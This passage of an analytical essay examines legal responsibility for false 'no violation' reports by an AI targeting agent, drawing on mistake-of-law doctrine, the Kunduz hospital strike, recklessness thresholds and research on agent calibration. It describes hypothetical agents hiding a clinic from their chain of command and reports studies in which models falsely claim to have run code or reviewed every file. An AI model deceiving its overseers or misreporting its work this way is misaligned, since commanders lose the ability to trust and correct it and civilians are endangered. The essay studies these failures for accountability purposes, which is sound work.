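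The sceptical argument does not remove human responsibility, because the law examines the human's state of mind. A person who deliberately uses a machine to commit a crime is as guilty as if he had used any other tool. Responsibility is harder to establish in what Abbott and Sarch call a "hard AI crime", in which a system does something that would be criminal for a person, although no one designed or used it for that purpose. An accomplice is normally liable only if someone else committed the main crime. Ashton explains that a machine commits no crime in law, so a human cannot be its accomplice.

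American military law punishes a person who signs a false official document only if he knows that it is false and intends to deceive. In the strike example, an operator who signs the agent's "no" in good faith is therefore not guilty of that offence, even in version E. He might be guilty of dereliction of duty if his duties included checking the entry, because negligence can be enough for that offence.

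Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander can be responsible for crimes that his forces commit if he knew or should have known of them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. This rule, too, requires a crime by someone else, so it does not apply if the pilot and the approving officer acted honestly and only the agent had the information about the clinic. The commander then answers for his own decisions, such as approving the strike despite a warning or fielding an agent that he knew to be unreliable.

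Developers face scrutiny over what they learned from testing. Gervais and Nay argue that releasing a system into a high-risk field without adequate safeguards can be reckless when the developer knows that the system pursues goals in ways nobody fully controls. Refusing to run available stress tests might support a finding of willful blindness. A developer's knowledge matters in civil law too. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from certain design-defect claims, but only if the contractor had warned the government of dangers known to the contractor but not to the government.

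A gap remains when everyone involved was careful. Suppose that in version E the developer tested thoroughly, the commander relied on the results, and the operator made every check his duties required. None of them is guilty of anything, although an agent deliberately misled its own chain of command. Gervais and Nay would narrow the gap with carefully limited endangerment offences, which punish people for creating an unjustifiable risk whether or not harm follows. Those offences would cover careless deployment, but they would not and should not cover the careful people in this example.

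Diagnosis needs the least from the machine. An engineer can restate each version without a single mental term:

| Version | What the engineer looks for | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| A, stale list | No input identified the clinic | Update the data |
| B, armed guard | The clinic was in the input, and the entry followed from a wrong rule | Correct the legal instructions |
| C, 20 per cent | An estimate influenced the agent's other steps but is missing from the report | Require the estimate on the form |
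| D, skipped query | The agent skips the query only when the result could halt the mission | Make the query automatic |
| E, hidden clinic | The "no" changes to "yes" when no reader can be misled | Withdraw the agent and retrain it |

A sceptic who refuses to call any row "knowledge" or "intent" can still accept every row as a description of a fault. Evidence about the particular agent could defeat the diagnosis, for instance by showing that its answers change so much with the wording of the question that no row fits.

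The diagnosis can also change what the humans are guilty of. Ashton suggests that finding intent in an algorithm could be evidence of its owner's state of mind, though not conclusive evidence. If a developer learns from a rerun that its agent hides clinics, and a commander keeps using the agent after receiving that result, neither can claim ignorance the next time the agent falsely answers "no".

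## Honest error: mistakes about the facts and mistakes about the law

In versions A and B of the strike report, the agent believed what it wrote. It was mistaken about a fact in version A and about a rule in version B. Criminal law readily excuses mistakes about the facts but seldom excuses mistakes about the law.

### Why the law treats them differently

A woman who leaves a restaurant with a stranger's coat, thinking it is hers, is not a thief, because theft requires her to know that the coat belongs to someone else. Section 2.04 of the *Model Penal Code* recognises this kind of defence, which amounts to arguing that the prosecution has not proved its case.

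The section covers mistakes of law in the same words, but these mistakes are seldom a defence, because most offences do not require the defendant to know that the conduct is a crime. A man who knowingly carries a hidden knife where the law forbids it can be convicted even if he has never heard of the ban.

The usual justification for not excusing ignorance of the law is that ignorance is easy to claim and hard to disprove, and that an excuse would reward people who avoid learning the rules. This justification is weaker for technical rules that nobody would guess, and most of the exceptions concern such rules.

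### When a mistake of law does count

Some offences have an element that depends on a legal question. If a man misunderstands his divorce settlement and takes a car he thinks is now his, his mistake is about property law, but he still doesn't know the car belongs to someone else. The "no" in version B falls into this category too, because it is a legal label.

The Code also protects people who reasonably rely on an official statement of the law, such as a court decision or an interpretation by the responsible agency, that later turns out to be wrong. The defendant has to prove this defence.

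Finally, a statute can make knowledge of the law part of the crime. John Cheek, an airline pilot, stopped filing income tax returns after anti-tax activists persuaded him that wages were not income. The trial judge told the jury that only a reasonable misunderstanding could help him. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. The tax offences required wilfulness, which the Court defined as the "voluntary, intentional violation of a known legal duty", and a sincere misunderstanding rules out wilfulness even if it is unreasonable. The Court did not extend this to Cheek's belief that the tax laws were unconstitutional, because someone with that belief knows what the law requires and rejects it. A defendant who claims a far-fetched belief still has more trouble persuading a jury that he held it, and a second jury convicted Cheek.

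The distinction between misunderstanding a rule and rejecting it also applies to the strike report. An agent that thinks a sentry's presence ends a clinic's protection misunderstands the rule. If the agent knows the rule but writes "no" because it considers the rule outdated, it has not made an honest mistake about the law.

Article 32 of the Rome Statute follows a similar pattern for war crimes. A mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility only if it negates the mental element of the crime. A mistake about whether a type of conduct is a crime is no defence, but a mistake of law can excuse if it negates the mental element or falls under Article 33, which deals with orders.

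### Orders and the information available at the time

Under Article 33, a subordinate who commits a war crime on orders escapes responsibility only if he had a legal duty to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

The last condition limits what a soldier can claim to have honestly believed. In June 1918 a German submarine sank the hospital ship *Llandovery Castle*, and its crew then fired on survivors in the lifeboats. A German court convicted two of the officers in 1921 although they had acted on their captain's orders. It held that the rule against killing defenceless people in lifeboats was simple and that everyone knew it. Most targeting rules are less obvious, so soldiers can make genuine mistakes about them.

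Another rule, which lawyers call the Rendulic rule, concerns people who act on a mistaken view of the facts. In 1944 General Lothar Rendulic ordered his retreating troops to destroy homes and infrastructure across northern Norway because he expected Soviet forces to follow. They did not follow as he had feared, so the destruction was unnecessary. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948, while convicting him of other crimes. It judged the situation as it had appeared to him at the time and held that a faulty conclusion was not criminal if he had weighed the factors and possibilities before him.

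The rule protects a commander from hindsight but does not excuse him for ignoring information he could have obtained. That limit matters more for an AI agent than for a general in the Arctic, because an agent with database access can retrieve a great deal of information in seconds. For such an agent, "the information available" could mean the text in front of the model or everything that one query would have returned. The first reading would excuse almost any agent whose operators gave it poor inputs. The second is closer to how the law treats people who have time to check, at least when the agent had a reason to run the query.

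### Honest belief and reasonable belief

Whether a mistaken belief must also be reasonable depends on the offence. Where a crime requires purpose or knowledge, an honest belief is normally enough, even if it is absurd, because the person still lacks the required mental state. *State of New Jersey v. Ronald Sexton*, in which a young man shot a friend with a gun he said he had thought was empty, explains that under the Code a mistake need not be reasonable unless the legislature requires only a minimal mental state. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission drafted the same rule for purpose and knowledge but treated recklessness separately. A person who holds an unreasonable belief while aware that it may be wrong can still be reckless. Only a reasonable mistake helps against a charge of negligence.

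American military courts make a similar distinction. A mistake about an element that requires specific intent or actual knowledge need only be honest, but for offences that require only general intent, the mistake must also be reasonable.

International law is less uniform. After Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic wrote essays comparing how its branches treat mistakes of fact in the use of lethal force. For a war crime that requires intent, an honest mistake about the target generally defeats the charge. Human rights law is stricter. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the case of Jean Charles de Menezes, whom London police had shot after mistaking him for a suicide bomber. The court examined whether the officers' belief was honest and genuine, and whether they had good reasons for it from their own point of view.

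State responsibility is the least settled part. Regojo Montero, in a student thesis on the airliner case, describes the law on factual mistakes as fragmented across four fields of international law. He regards the shooting-down as negligent and inexcusable, and argues that even reasonable mistakes should only reduce the reparations a state owes. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* considers weapons that use AI and argues that responsibility is hard to assign because the effect of mistakes in the law of war is unclear, not because of the AI. On that view, a state remains responsible through the commander who authorises the weapon's use.

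### The Kunduz hospital

The American strike on the Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz shows how many separate beliefs an "honest mistake" can involve. On the night of 2 October 2015, an AC-130 gunship flew to the city to support US special forces and their Afghan partners, who were fighting the Taliban there. An Afghan unit planned to raid an Afghan intelligence service compound that the ground commander believed the Taliban controlled. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) details how the crew fired on the hospital instead.

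The aircraft took off 69 minutes early, without the usual briefing and maps. One of its communications systems failed on the way, and the crew did not receive a file showing the hospital's location, which headquarters had emailed to them, before the strike. They took evasive measures against a threat from the ground, which made it harder to locate targets precisely. The coordinates they received for the compound matched an open field, so they searched nearby and found a large compound about 300 metres away.

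The American ground commander could not see this compound. Through his air controller, he passed on an Afghan description of a walled site with several buildings and an arched gate, which roughly fitted the hospital. When the gunship moved directly overhead and a crew member entered the coordinates again, the sensors showed the correct compound instead. The crew asked for a fuller description and then settled on the hospital.

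They had watched it for 68 minutes and seen nine people, none of them visibly armed or doing anything hostile. They fired 211 rounds over half an hour. The investigators counted 30 dead, but the later figure is 42.

The investigators concluded that nobody in the aircraft or on the ground knew the building was a hospital. But the hospital had been on the military's no-strike list for almost a year, and at least 35 people had received its coordinates by email. The investigators therefore found that the ground commander and the aircraft commander both had "a duty to know" that the compound was protected, and the resources to find out. They also found that it was unreasonable to believe that either the hospital or the intended compound was a lawful target, and that the strike violated the law of armed conflict.

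Their findings about the ground commander were harsher. He said he had ordered the strike because an Afghan convoy was under fire near the target. The convoy was about nine kilometres away and nobody was attacking it. The investigators accepted that he was honestly mistaken about the hospital, but they found his justification for the strike implausible and internally inconsistent. They concluded that he had wilfully violated the rules of engagement by ordering an offensive strike under a rule that covered only self-defence.

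Many commands also had difficulty explaining the rules on the use of force, and the ground commander was unsure which authorities he was operating under that night. The service members had all received training on these rules.

The first rounds landed at 2:08 a.m., and MSF telephoned the US military at 2:19. By 2:25 the special operations headquarters had realised that the gunship was firing on a hospital, but the order to cease fire did not come until 2:38. After 2:25 the headquarters could no longer claim an honest mistake about the building, though the crew still could.

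CENTCOM (2016), the US command responsible for the region, attributed the strike to unintentional human errors and equipment failures. It accepted that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict but said this was not a war crime, because none of them knew they were striking a medical facility. The military considered disciplining sixteen service members. The measures taken included reprimands, removal from command and retraining, but nobody faced criminal charges. The military also began loading the no-strike list into aircraft before take-off, which is the kind of repair that version A calls for.

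MSF rejected this conclusion. In November 2015 it had already called the errors gross negligence and violations of the rules of war, and in April 2016 it said it could not be satisfied with an investigation by the military alone. Human Rights Watch objected to the legal standard. Its researcher Patricia Gossman said that recklessness can be enough for a war crime under customary international law (The Intercept, *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings*, 2016).

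Just Security's *Recklessness, War Crimes, and the Kunduz Hospital Bombing* agrees that customary law offers support for that view but notes that the Rome Statute requires intent, and that few people disputed that the error was unintended. In *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (Opinio Juris, 2016), Jens Ohlin saw enough evidence for a prosecutor to argue recklessness but thought the existing crime of "intentionally" attacking civilians did not fit. He argued that if "intentionally" covered recklessness, it would also cover knowing that a lawful strike will kill some bystanders, and every such strike would then count as an intentional attack on civilians. He preferred a new crime of recklessly attacking civilians.

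Readers of Ohlin's article disagreed about what the crew had honestly believed. One, an experienced trial lawyer, thought no jury would convict people who sincerely took the building for an enemy position. Another replied that the crew had chosen the building largely because it was T-shaped, and that deliberately firing on a building without good grounds to think it is a military target is illegal, even if no one suspects it is a hospital. The second argument is stronger on legality, but it does not show that the crew's belief was insincere. Hathaway and Khan (2024) argue in *“Mistakes” In War* that some errors that militaries call mistakes are criminally culpable, and that states as well as individuals are legally responsible for preventing certain mistakes.

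### The stale list and the armed guard

The agent in version A is in much the same position as the gunship crew, but it has a better excuse because nothing it read contradicted its list. Under Article 32, as under the Code, the mistake rules out intent and knowledge. The remaining question is whether the mistake was reasonable. It probably was if the list was recent and came from the proper source, but a newer list among its own files would count against the agent. The crew at Kunduz had a warning of that kind when they re-entered the coordinates and a second compound appeared.

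For version B, the relevant rule is Article 13 of Additional Protocol I. It says that a civilian medical unit loses its protection only if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian function, to commit acts harmful to the enemy. Under the article, it is not a harmful act for sentries to guard the unit, for its staff to carry light individual weapons to defend themselves and their patients, or for the unit to contain weapons taken from the wounded or soldiers who are there for medical reasons. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but it has ratified the First Geneva Convention, which contains a similar rule about guards at military medical units.

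The agent also missed the rule that an attacker must warn a medical unit before attacking it, even when the unit has lost its protection. The warning must set a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and the attacker may strike only if the warning goes unheeded. In Truthdig's *Kunduz Hospital Bombing*, the law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell said that if US forces thought the Taliban were firing from the hospital, the critical question was whether they had warned it. Nobody warned the clinic in the example, so the strike would have been unlawful even if the agent had been right about the guard.

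A human who misread the sentry rule would have little defence for the strike. A lawyer could argue that the Rome Statute crime covers only hospitals that are not military objectives, and that someone who thinks a guarded clinic is a military objective does not intend to attack a protected one. This argument is difficult because, under the Elements of Crimes that accompany the Statute, awareness of the facts that give a person protection is enough for several related war crimes. Accepting the argument would also give commanders a stronger defence the less law they knew.

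None of this changes the false entry, which remains an honest legal error however serious the strike was.

Kunduz could easily have become a case like version B. Wounded Taliban fighters were patients in the hospital, and some Afghan officials at first suggested that insurgents had taken up positions there. The investigation found no specific intelligence confirming that fighters used the hospital as a base, and the crew knew nothing about the patients. If the crew had known about them and concluded that their presence made the hospital a target, the mistake would have been about the law rather than the facts.

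### Proportionality

Some judgments do not divide neatly into fact and law. An attack on a lawful military target can still be illegal if it will cause too much civilian harm. The Rome Statute makes it a crime to launch an attack in the knowledge that such harm will be "clearly excessive in relation to the concrete and direct overall military advantage anticipated".

Suppose the target had been an ammunition depot next to the clinic, and the agent had reported that the strike was proportionate. It might have expected two deaths when a competent estimate was twenty, which is a mistake of fact. It might have counted the effect on enemy morale as a military advantage, which is arguably a mistake of law. Or it might have had the right figures and the right rule and still judged that destroying a half-empty depot was worth twenty lives. That judgment applies a legal standard, but no statute sets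 how many deaths a given military advantage can justify, and reasonable commanders would disagree about cases that are neither clearly proportionate nor clearly disproportionate.

For most terms that involve a value judgment, the Elements of Crimes do not require the accused to have made that judgment himself. They make an exception for the war crime of launching a disproportionate attack, where he must have made the judgment and the assessment must rest on the information he had at the time. A commander who sincerely thought the harm was not excessive may therefore lack the required knowledge, although his error looks more like one of law than of fact.

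An agent can make an error easier to identify by reporting the expected deaths, the expected advantage and its conclusion in separate fields. If it recorded only "proportionate: yes", a reviewer couldn't tell whether it had made a bad forecast or applied the wrong standard.

### Sources of honest legal error in a model

A language model can write a wrong legal label in good faith for several reasons, and they call for different repairs.

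The simplest is missing facts, as in version A. The model applies the right rule to a depot that was really a clinic.

The model can also misread a rule that is in front of it. Suppose the targeting cell supplies the correct text of Article 13 with an accurate site file, and the model treats the list of permitted things as a list of things that end protection. People also make this kind of mistake when they read long documents full of exceptions and double negatives.

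A third possibility is that the model learned the rule wrongly in training. Its training text includes the Geneva Conventions, but also news reports, speeches and online arguments, many of which contain the claim that armed men on the premises make a hospital a target. Training rewards the model for predicting all of this text, and the accurate statement of a rule is not always the most common one. The error can then recur in every case that involves a guard, across every copy of the model, whereas a human officer who misremembers a rule usually affects only his own cases.

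The prompt can also give the agent the belief. If the unit's standing instructions state that guarded sites are military objectives, the agent is like a person who relies on an official but wrong interpretation of the law, and the fault lies mainly with whoever wrote the instructions. If an outsider put the same sentence in a document that the agent reads, the agent would be the victim of a deception. Neither excuse applies if the prompt tells the agent to write "no" whatever happened, because that is an order to misreport and gives the agent no belief about the law. The idea of manifest unlawfulness fits that case well.

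These mistakes are honest only if the model would have written the same label whatever the consequences for the mission. A misreading that appears only when the correct reading would stop an operation belongs in another category.

### Tests of models on the law of war

There are still few published tests of how well language models know and apply the law of armed conflict. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (October 2025) described a 2025 study by Mavi and colleagues as one of the only published papers that explicitly evaluated models against humanitarian law. Mavi and colleagues gave models unlawful targeting orders and treated refusal as a sign that the model followed the law. *Red Lines and Grey Zones* instead had models choose a sequence of actions in a changing simulated conflict, which is closer to what an agent does.

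Two larger tests followed in 2026. *WARBENCH* (2026) tests leading commercial models on military decisions under extreme conditions to look for blind spots about international law. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tests 21 commercial and open-source models for accuracy and refusal, using 519 prompts based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the US military's ethics regulation. It reports systematic failures and substantial variation between the models.

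Refusals are poor evidence of honest error. A model can refuse an unlawful order because the message mentions killing, without having identified any rule, and it can comply with one despite knowing the rule. Accuracy on doctrinal questions is better evidence, but even a high average would not show whether a model gets the sentry rule right. All four tests also differ from the task in the strike report, where the agent has to put a legal label on an action it has already taken.

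The most informative scores come from a neighbouring field, international human rights law. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) presents a pilot test of legal reasoning in that field. Human rights lawyers and professionals annotated realistic scenarios, and the tasks follow the steps of legal analysis, which are finding the issue, stating the rule, applying it and proposing a remedy. Overall accuracy ranged from 0.339 for the weakest model to 0.577 for the strongest, and scores on individual tasks ranged from 0.025 to 0.774. The same kind of system can therefore do well on one part of a legal problem and fail almost completely on another. Because the test is a pilot and covers human rights law rather than the law of war, its results do not predict how often a current model would mislabel a strike.

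### Whether a model that has read the law can claim ignorance of it

A critic could argue that version B is impossible for a language model. The model's training text probably included the Geneva Conventions, the Additional Protocols, military manuals and extensive commentary. Unlike a lieutenant who may never have read Article 13, the model has processed it many times, so no one can claim that it did not know the rule.

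This changes little in the argument about the strike, because ignorance of the law would rarely excuse even the lieutenant. But it matters for the report, where the question is whether the agent believed its own label.

A model that has seen a rule in training may still misapply it in a particular case. Training adjusts the numbers that determine what the model writes next, rather than storing statutes for it to consult, and its answers can depend heavily on how a case is worded. A model might answer correctly when asked whether sentries end a hospital's protection, but fail to apply the rule to a site file that mentions "one armed male at entrance" and never uses the word "sentry". People fail in the same way. The service members at Kunduz had been trained on the rules of engagement, but many could not explain those rules to the investigators.

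The objection has some force, because a model that has been exposed to a rule is less likely to be simply ignorant of it. If the model states the sentry rule correctly whenever someone asks, it has learned the rule, so it either failed to apply it or chose not to. How much benefit of the doubt the agent deserves then depends on how hard the rule is to apply. Recognising that nobody may fire on survivors in a lifeboat takes hardly any legal skill, so a model that can recite that rule and still labels such an attack lawful has probably not made an honest mistake. Deciding whether twenty deaths are excessive takes a great deal of skill, so an honest mistake there is plausible. The sentry rule is closer in difficulty to the lifeboat rule, but an agent can apply it only after recognising the man at the door as a sentry.

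## Recklessness: reporting "no violation" despite a known risk of being wrong

An agent can also write a label that it knows might be false, without knowing that it is false. In version C of the strike report, the agent estimated a 20 per cent chance of a clinic, but wrote "no" and left the estimate out.

### The parts of the definition

Under the *Model Penal Code*, recklessness, unlike negligence, requires the person to be aware of the substantial and unjustifiable risk. A driver who sees the brake warning light and keeps driving is reckless, while one who never looks at the dashboard is at most negligent.

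Taking a known risk is not always reckless. *Commentary on §702-206*, the official commentary on Hawaii's version of the rule, repeats an example from the Model Penal Code's drafters: a surgeon who performs an operation that will probably kill the patient isn't reckless if the patient has no safer chance. To be reckless, a person must be aware of the risk but doesn't have to agree that it was unjustifiable. The court decides whether it was, so an agent could not avoid being classed as reckless by placing a low value on clinics.

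Legal systems have disagreed about whether people who give no thought to an obvious risk are reckless. English law counted them as reckless in criminal damage cases from 1981, when the House of Lords decided *R v Caldwell*, until 2003, when it overruled that decision. American law generally treats them as negligent, but *Intoxication, Recklessness, and Negligence* (2012) explains that a defendant who got drunk voluntarily usually counts as reckless even if he was unaware of the risk. A unit that told its agent never to estimate the chance of error would make the agent similarly unaware. But the blame would belong to the unit, because the agent, unlike the drinker, did not choose its condition.

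### How likely a violation has to be

Whether the risk in version C was justifiable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. As an invented example, suppose a needless "yes" does 1 unit of harm, mostly by wasting an officer's time, and a missed violation does 50. Let p be the probability that a violation occurred.

Writing "no" does harm only if there was a violation, so its expected loss is 50p, while writing "yes" wastes time only if there was none, so its expected loss is 1 − p. Flagging the strike is better when 50p > 1 − p, that is, when p is above 1/51, or about 2 per cent. If we treat the agent's 20 per cent as the chance of a violation, its silent "no" has an expected loss of 10, against 0.8 for a flag.

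In general, if a needless flag costs F and a missed violation costs M, the threshold is F/(F + M).

| Needless flag | Missed violation | Flag above | Expected cost of "no" at 20% | Expected cost of "yes" at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2.0% | 10 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 9.1% | 2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 33.3% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 50 | 28.6% | 10 | 16 |

The "no" in version C is justifiable only if a missed violation is less than four times as bad as a needless flag. A ratio that low is hard to defend when the violation is a destroyed clinic. The last row could describe a unit where every flag grounds the aircraft for days. A silent "no" would then do less harm, but the unit would do better to change what happens after a flag.

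Recklessness also requires a gross departure from proper conduct, and the calculation doesn't show whether the choice was one. With a 3 per cent risk and the original figures, the expected loss is 1.5 for "no" and 0.97 for "yes". Writing "no" is then a mistake, but few people would call it a gross one. At 20 per cent, the expected loss for "no" is more than twelve times that for "yes".

A 2 per cent threshold also produces many false alarms. If a hundred reports each carry a 3 per cent risk, flagging them all catches three violations on average and raises ninety-seven needless flags. Officers who read that many may stop reading carefully. The agent can reduce this problem by including its risk estimate with each flag, so that officers can start with the 20 per cent cases.

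### How well an agent's confidence matches its results

An investigator could look for awareness of the risk in a probability the agent states or a doubt it writes in its chain of thought. There may also be an internal signal, such as how strongly the model favours the word "no" over "yes", or a pattern in its activations. These are of little use as estimates of risk unless they are related to how often the model is wrong. A well-calibrated model, for example, is right 80 per cent of the time when it reports 80 per cent confidence.

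Agents have judged the risk of error badly in recent tests. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 programming tasks, then asked a second agent running on the same model how likely the finished work was to be correct. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the average prediction was 73 per cent and the success rate was 35 per cent. The figures were 77 and 22 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61 and 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. Confidence usually fell during the work, but by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed. Asking the second agent to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points.

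*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' confidence consistently exceeded their success rate. It suggests that agents tend to justify an action once they have committed to it. The scores were still useful for ranking cases, so an officer could use them to decide which reports to read first, but they were not reliable enough as probabilities for a 2 per cent threshold.

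Methods for estimating confidence in single answers transfer poorly to agents, whose early errors compound and whose tools add uncertainty. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, got better confidence estimates from a simple statistical model that used features of the agent's whole run.

An agent that is 73 per cent confident still accepts a 27 per cent chance of error, far more than the 1/51 allowed under the assumptions above, so overconfidence at that level is little excuse. But Gemini 3 Pro's average predicted chance of success before any work began was 99 per cent. If an agent sincerely puts the risk of error at 1 per cent when it is really 78 per cent, it has not consciously disregarded a large risk. Its mistake is honest, or negligent if it should have known better.

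### Whether models act on their doubts

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2026) tested whether models become more cautious when mistakes are penalized more heavily. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and declining to answer scored 0, so answering makes sense only when the model's confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 50, that threshold is 50/51. The same threshold applies in the strike report, where answering "no" makes sense only if the agent is at least that sure there was no violation.

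They varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100, and the models kept answering almost every question. On one very hard exam, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67 per cent at penalties of 10 or more, where a model should answer only if it is at least 91 per cent confident. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. Scores improved when the researchers applied the formula to the stated confidence to decide for the model.

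This looks a lot like recklessness, because the models stated a risk, were shown the consequences of being wrong, and went ahead. But Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that models do act on their uncertainty. They measured the confidence of four models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the questions again with an option to abstain. The models abstained more often on questions where their confidence had been low. When the researchers changed the activations of one model, Gemma 3 27B, to raise its confidence, it abstained less, and when they lowered its confidence, it abstained more.

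The instructions may explain the difference. Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain if no answer was clearly correct or, in another phase, if their confidence was below a stated threshold. Wang and colleagues stated the penalties and left the models to work out the threshold. If that is the reason, a unit should tell its agent to flag any risk above 2 per cent, instead of telling it that a missed violation is fifty times worse than a needless flag. Both experiments used questions and answers rather than agents, so this is a guess about the strike agent's behaviour. Kumaran and colleagues also excluded a fifth model because it abstained only 4 per cent of the time.

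Developers can build the threshold into training. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a scoring rule in which, at a threshold of 85 per cent, a correct answer earns 0.15, a mistake loses 0.85 and abstaining scores zero. Such a rule rewards caution, but it doesn't ensure that the model accurately estimates its chance of being right.

### When the signals disagree

Suppose someone asks the strike agent about the risk and it puts it at 1 per cent, but in its chain of thought it wrote that the building "could well be a clinic". The investigator has to decide which statement to believe, and the answer may differ between models.

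Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, studied a small agent built on the model Qwen2.5-7B. Before the agent was trained to predict its own results, its stated confidence was almost no help in predicting whether an attempt would succeed, and the spread of its next-word probabilities predicted success better. The training reversed that order. In a simulated web shop, the score for stated confidence rose from 0.46 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance, while the word-probability measure ended at 0.43. Part of the gain may reflect how far along the attempt was. In two of three environments, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output did at least as well as the trained confidence. An investigator would have to check which signal predicts the errors of the particular agent involved.

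Even a signal that predicts errors might not amount to awareness. On the functional account, it must also influence what the agent does. A reckless agent's doubt doesn't change its entry, which is still "no", so the investigator has to look for effects in the agent's other actions. If the agent ran two extra searches for medical sites, or warned another agent to keep ambulance routes open, and then wrote "no", it was probably aware of the risk.

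A doubt that appears once in the chain of thought and affects nothing else is weaker evidence, since the model may have reproduced a stock phrase. If the doubt exists only in the activations and doesn't affect what the agent does, negligence is the closer fit. An agent that states a low risk may still have doubts, since Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence and word probabilities each captured only part of the information the activations held about confidence.

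### Indifference to truth

The hardest case for this category is an agent that doesn't care whether the entry is true. In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. He distinguished it from lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to hide it.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, proposed a way to measure this in language models. For each statement, p is the probability that the model assigns to its being true, which they estimate from its answer to a multiple-choice question. The claim y is 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it says that it is false. Their Bullshit Index is

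BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q)).

Here μ₁ is the average p for the statements the model claims are true, and μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false. σ is the standard deviation of p, and q is the share of statements the model claims are true. The correlation r measures how closely the model's claims follow its beliefs.

In an invented example, an agent files eight strike reports. It gives the statement "there was no violation" a probability of 90 per cent in four cases and 30 per cent in the other four. If it writes "no" in the first four and "yes" in the rest, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it does the opposite, r is −1 and the index is again 0, because a systematic liar's claims also depend on its beliefs. If it writes "no" in two cases from each group, the average probability is 60 per cent for both answers, r is 0 and the index is 1. If it writes "no" all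 eight times, the index is undefined, because there are no "yes" answers from which to calculate μ₀. The formula therefore can't score an agent that ticks "no" every time without looking, which is probably the kind that would worry a commander most.

Liang and colleagues tested small Llama models as shop assistants before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. When the product information did not mention a feature the customer wanted, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had it 20.9 per cent of the time before this training and 84.5 per cent afterwards. When the information said the feature was missing, the rate rose from 11.8 to 67.9 per cent. The index rose by 0.285. Measurements of the model's beliefs suggest that it had become less likely to report what it believed, rather than more confused about the products.

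These were small models trained for immediate customer satisfaction, so the rates are weak evidence about a current agent in a targeting cell. The results for larger models are also hard to interpret. An appendix reports a correlation of −0.48 and an index of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini, but the formula gives an index of 0.52 for that correlation. Misplaced decimal points in the correlations would explain the mismatch.

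The shop assistant's false claims would fall into different legal categories. A model that claims a feature its information doesn't mention resembles version C. If the information shows that the feature is missing, the claim is closer to version E. If the model never considers whether the claim is true, it would be negligent at most under the Code, but could have been reckless under the *Caldwell* rule.

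The civil law of fraud is stricter about indifference than the Code. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, does not believe it, or makes it recklessly, without caring whether it is true. By that standard, an agent that writes "no" merely to complete the form would be making a fraudulent statement if it were a person. Under the Code, whether recklessness fits depends on whether the agent had noticed that it lacked the information, and so was aware of a risk.

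### Claiming a check that never took place

Models also make false statements about their own work. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a 2025 study by the research laboratory Transluce, describes a conversation in which o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, said it had run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. It had no means of doing this. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026), OpenAI later attributed such claims to graders that had rewarded successful-looking attempts during training.

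Smyth and colleagues asked agents built on twelve newer models to review sets of files small enough for each model to process. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though seeing a single distinctive line counted as reading a file. The agent explicitly claimed a full review in 52.8 per cent of those incomplete runs and did not mention the gap in another 27.5 per cent. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 per cent of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that had opened every file.

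OpenAI says it reduced o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a full review in 48.4 per cent of their incomplete runs. The test used only five tasks, which the researchers had designed to be demanding, so the rates may be lower in ordinary work.

Smyth and colleagues draw no conclusions about intent. A person who signs "I read every file" after reading half of them is lying, because he remembers what he read. An agent works from text that includes a record of its actions, so it more plausibly knows what it did than it would know a fact about a distant building. But after hundreds of steps, it may not have worked out which files it missed. If it can list them correctly when someone asks, the information was at least available to it.

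Some false claims have more innocent explanations. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) compared tool messages that left out an important disclosure with versions that included it. In one case, a search returned 20 documents and the assistant told the user there were no others. Agents overclaimed much less when the disclosure was included, for every type of message except those about where information came from. The agents that improved had been misled by the incomplete messages, so their errors are closer to version A.

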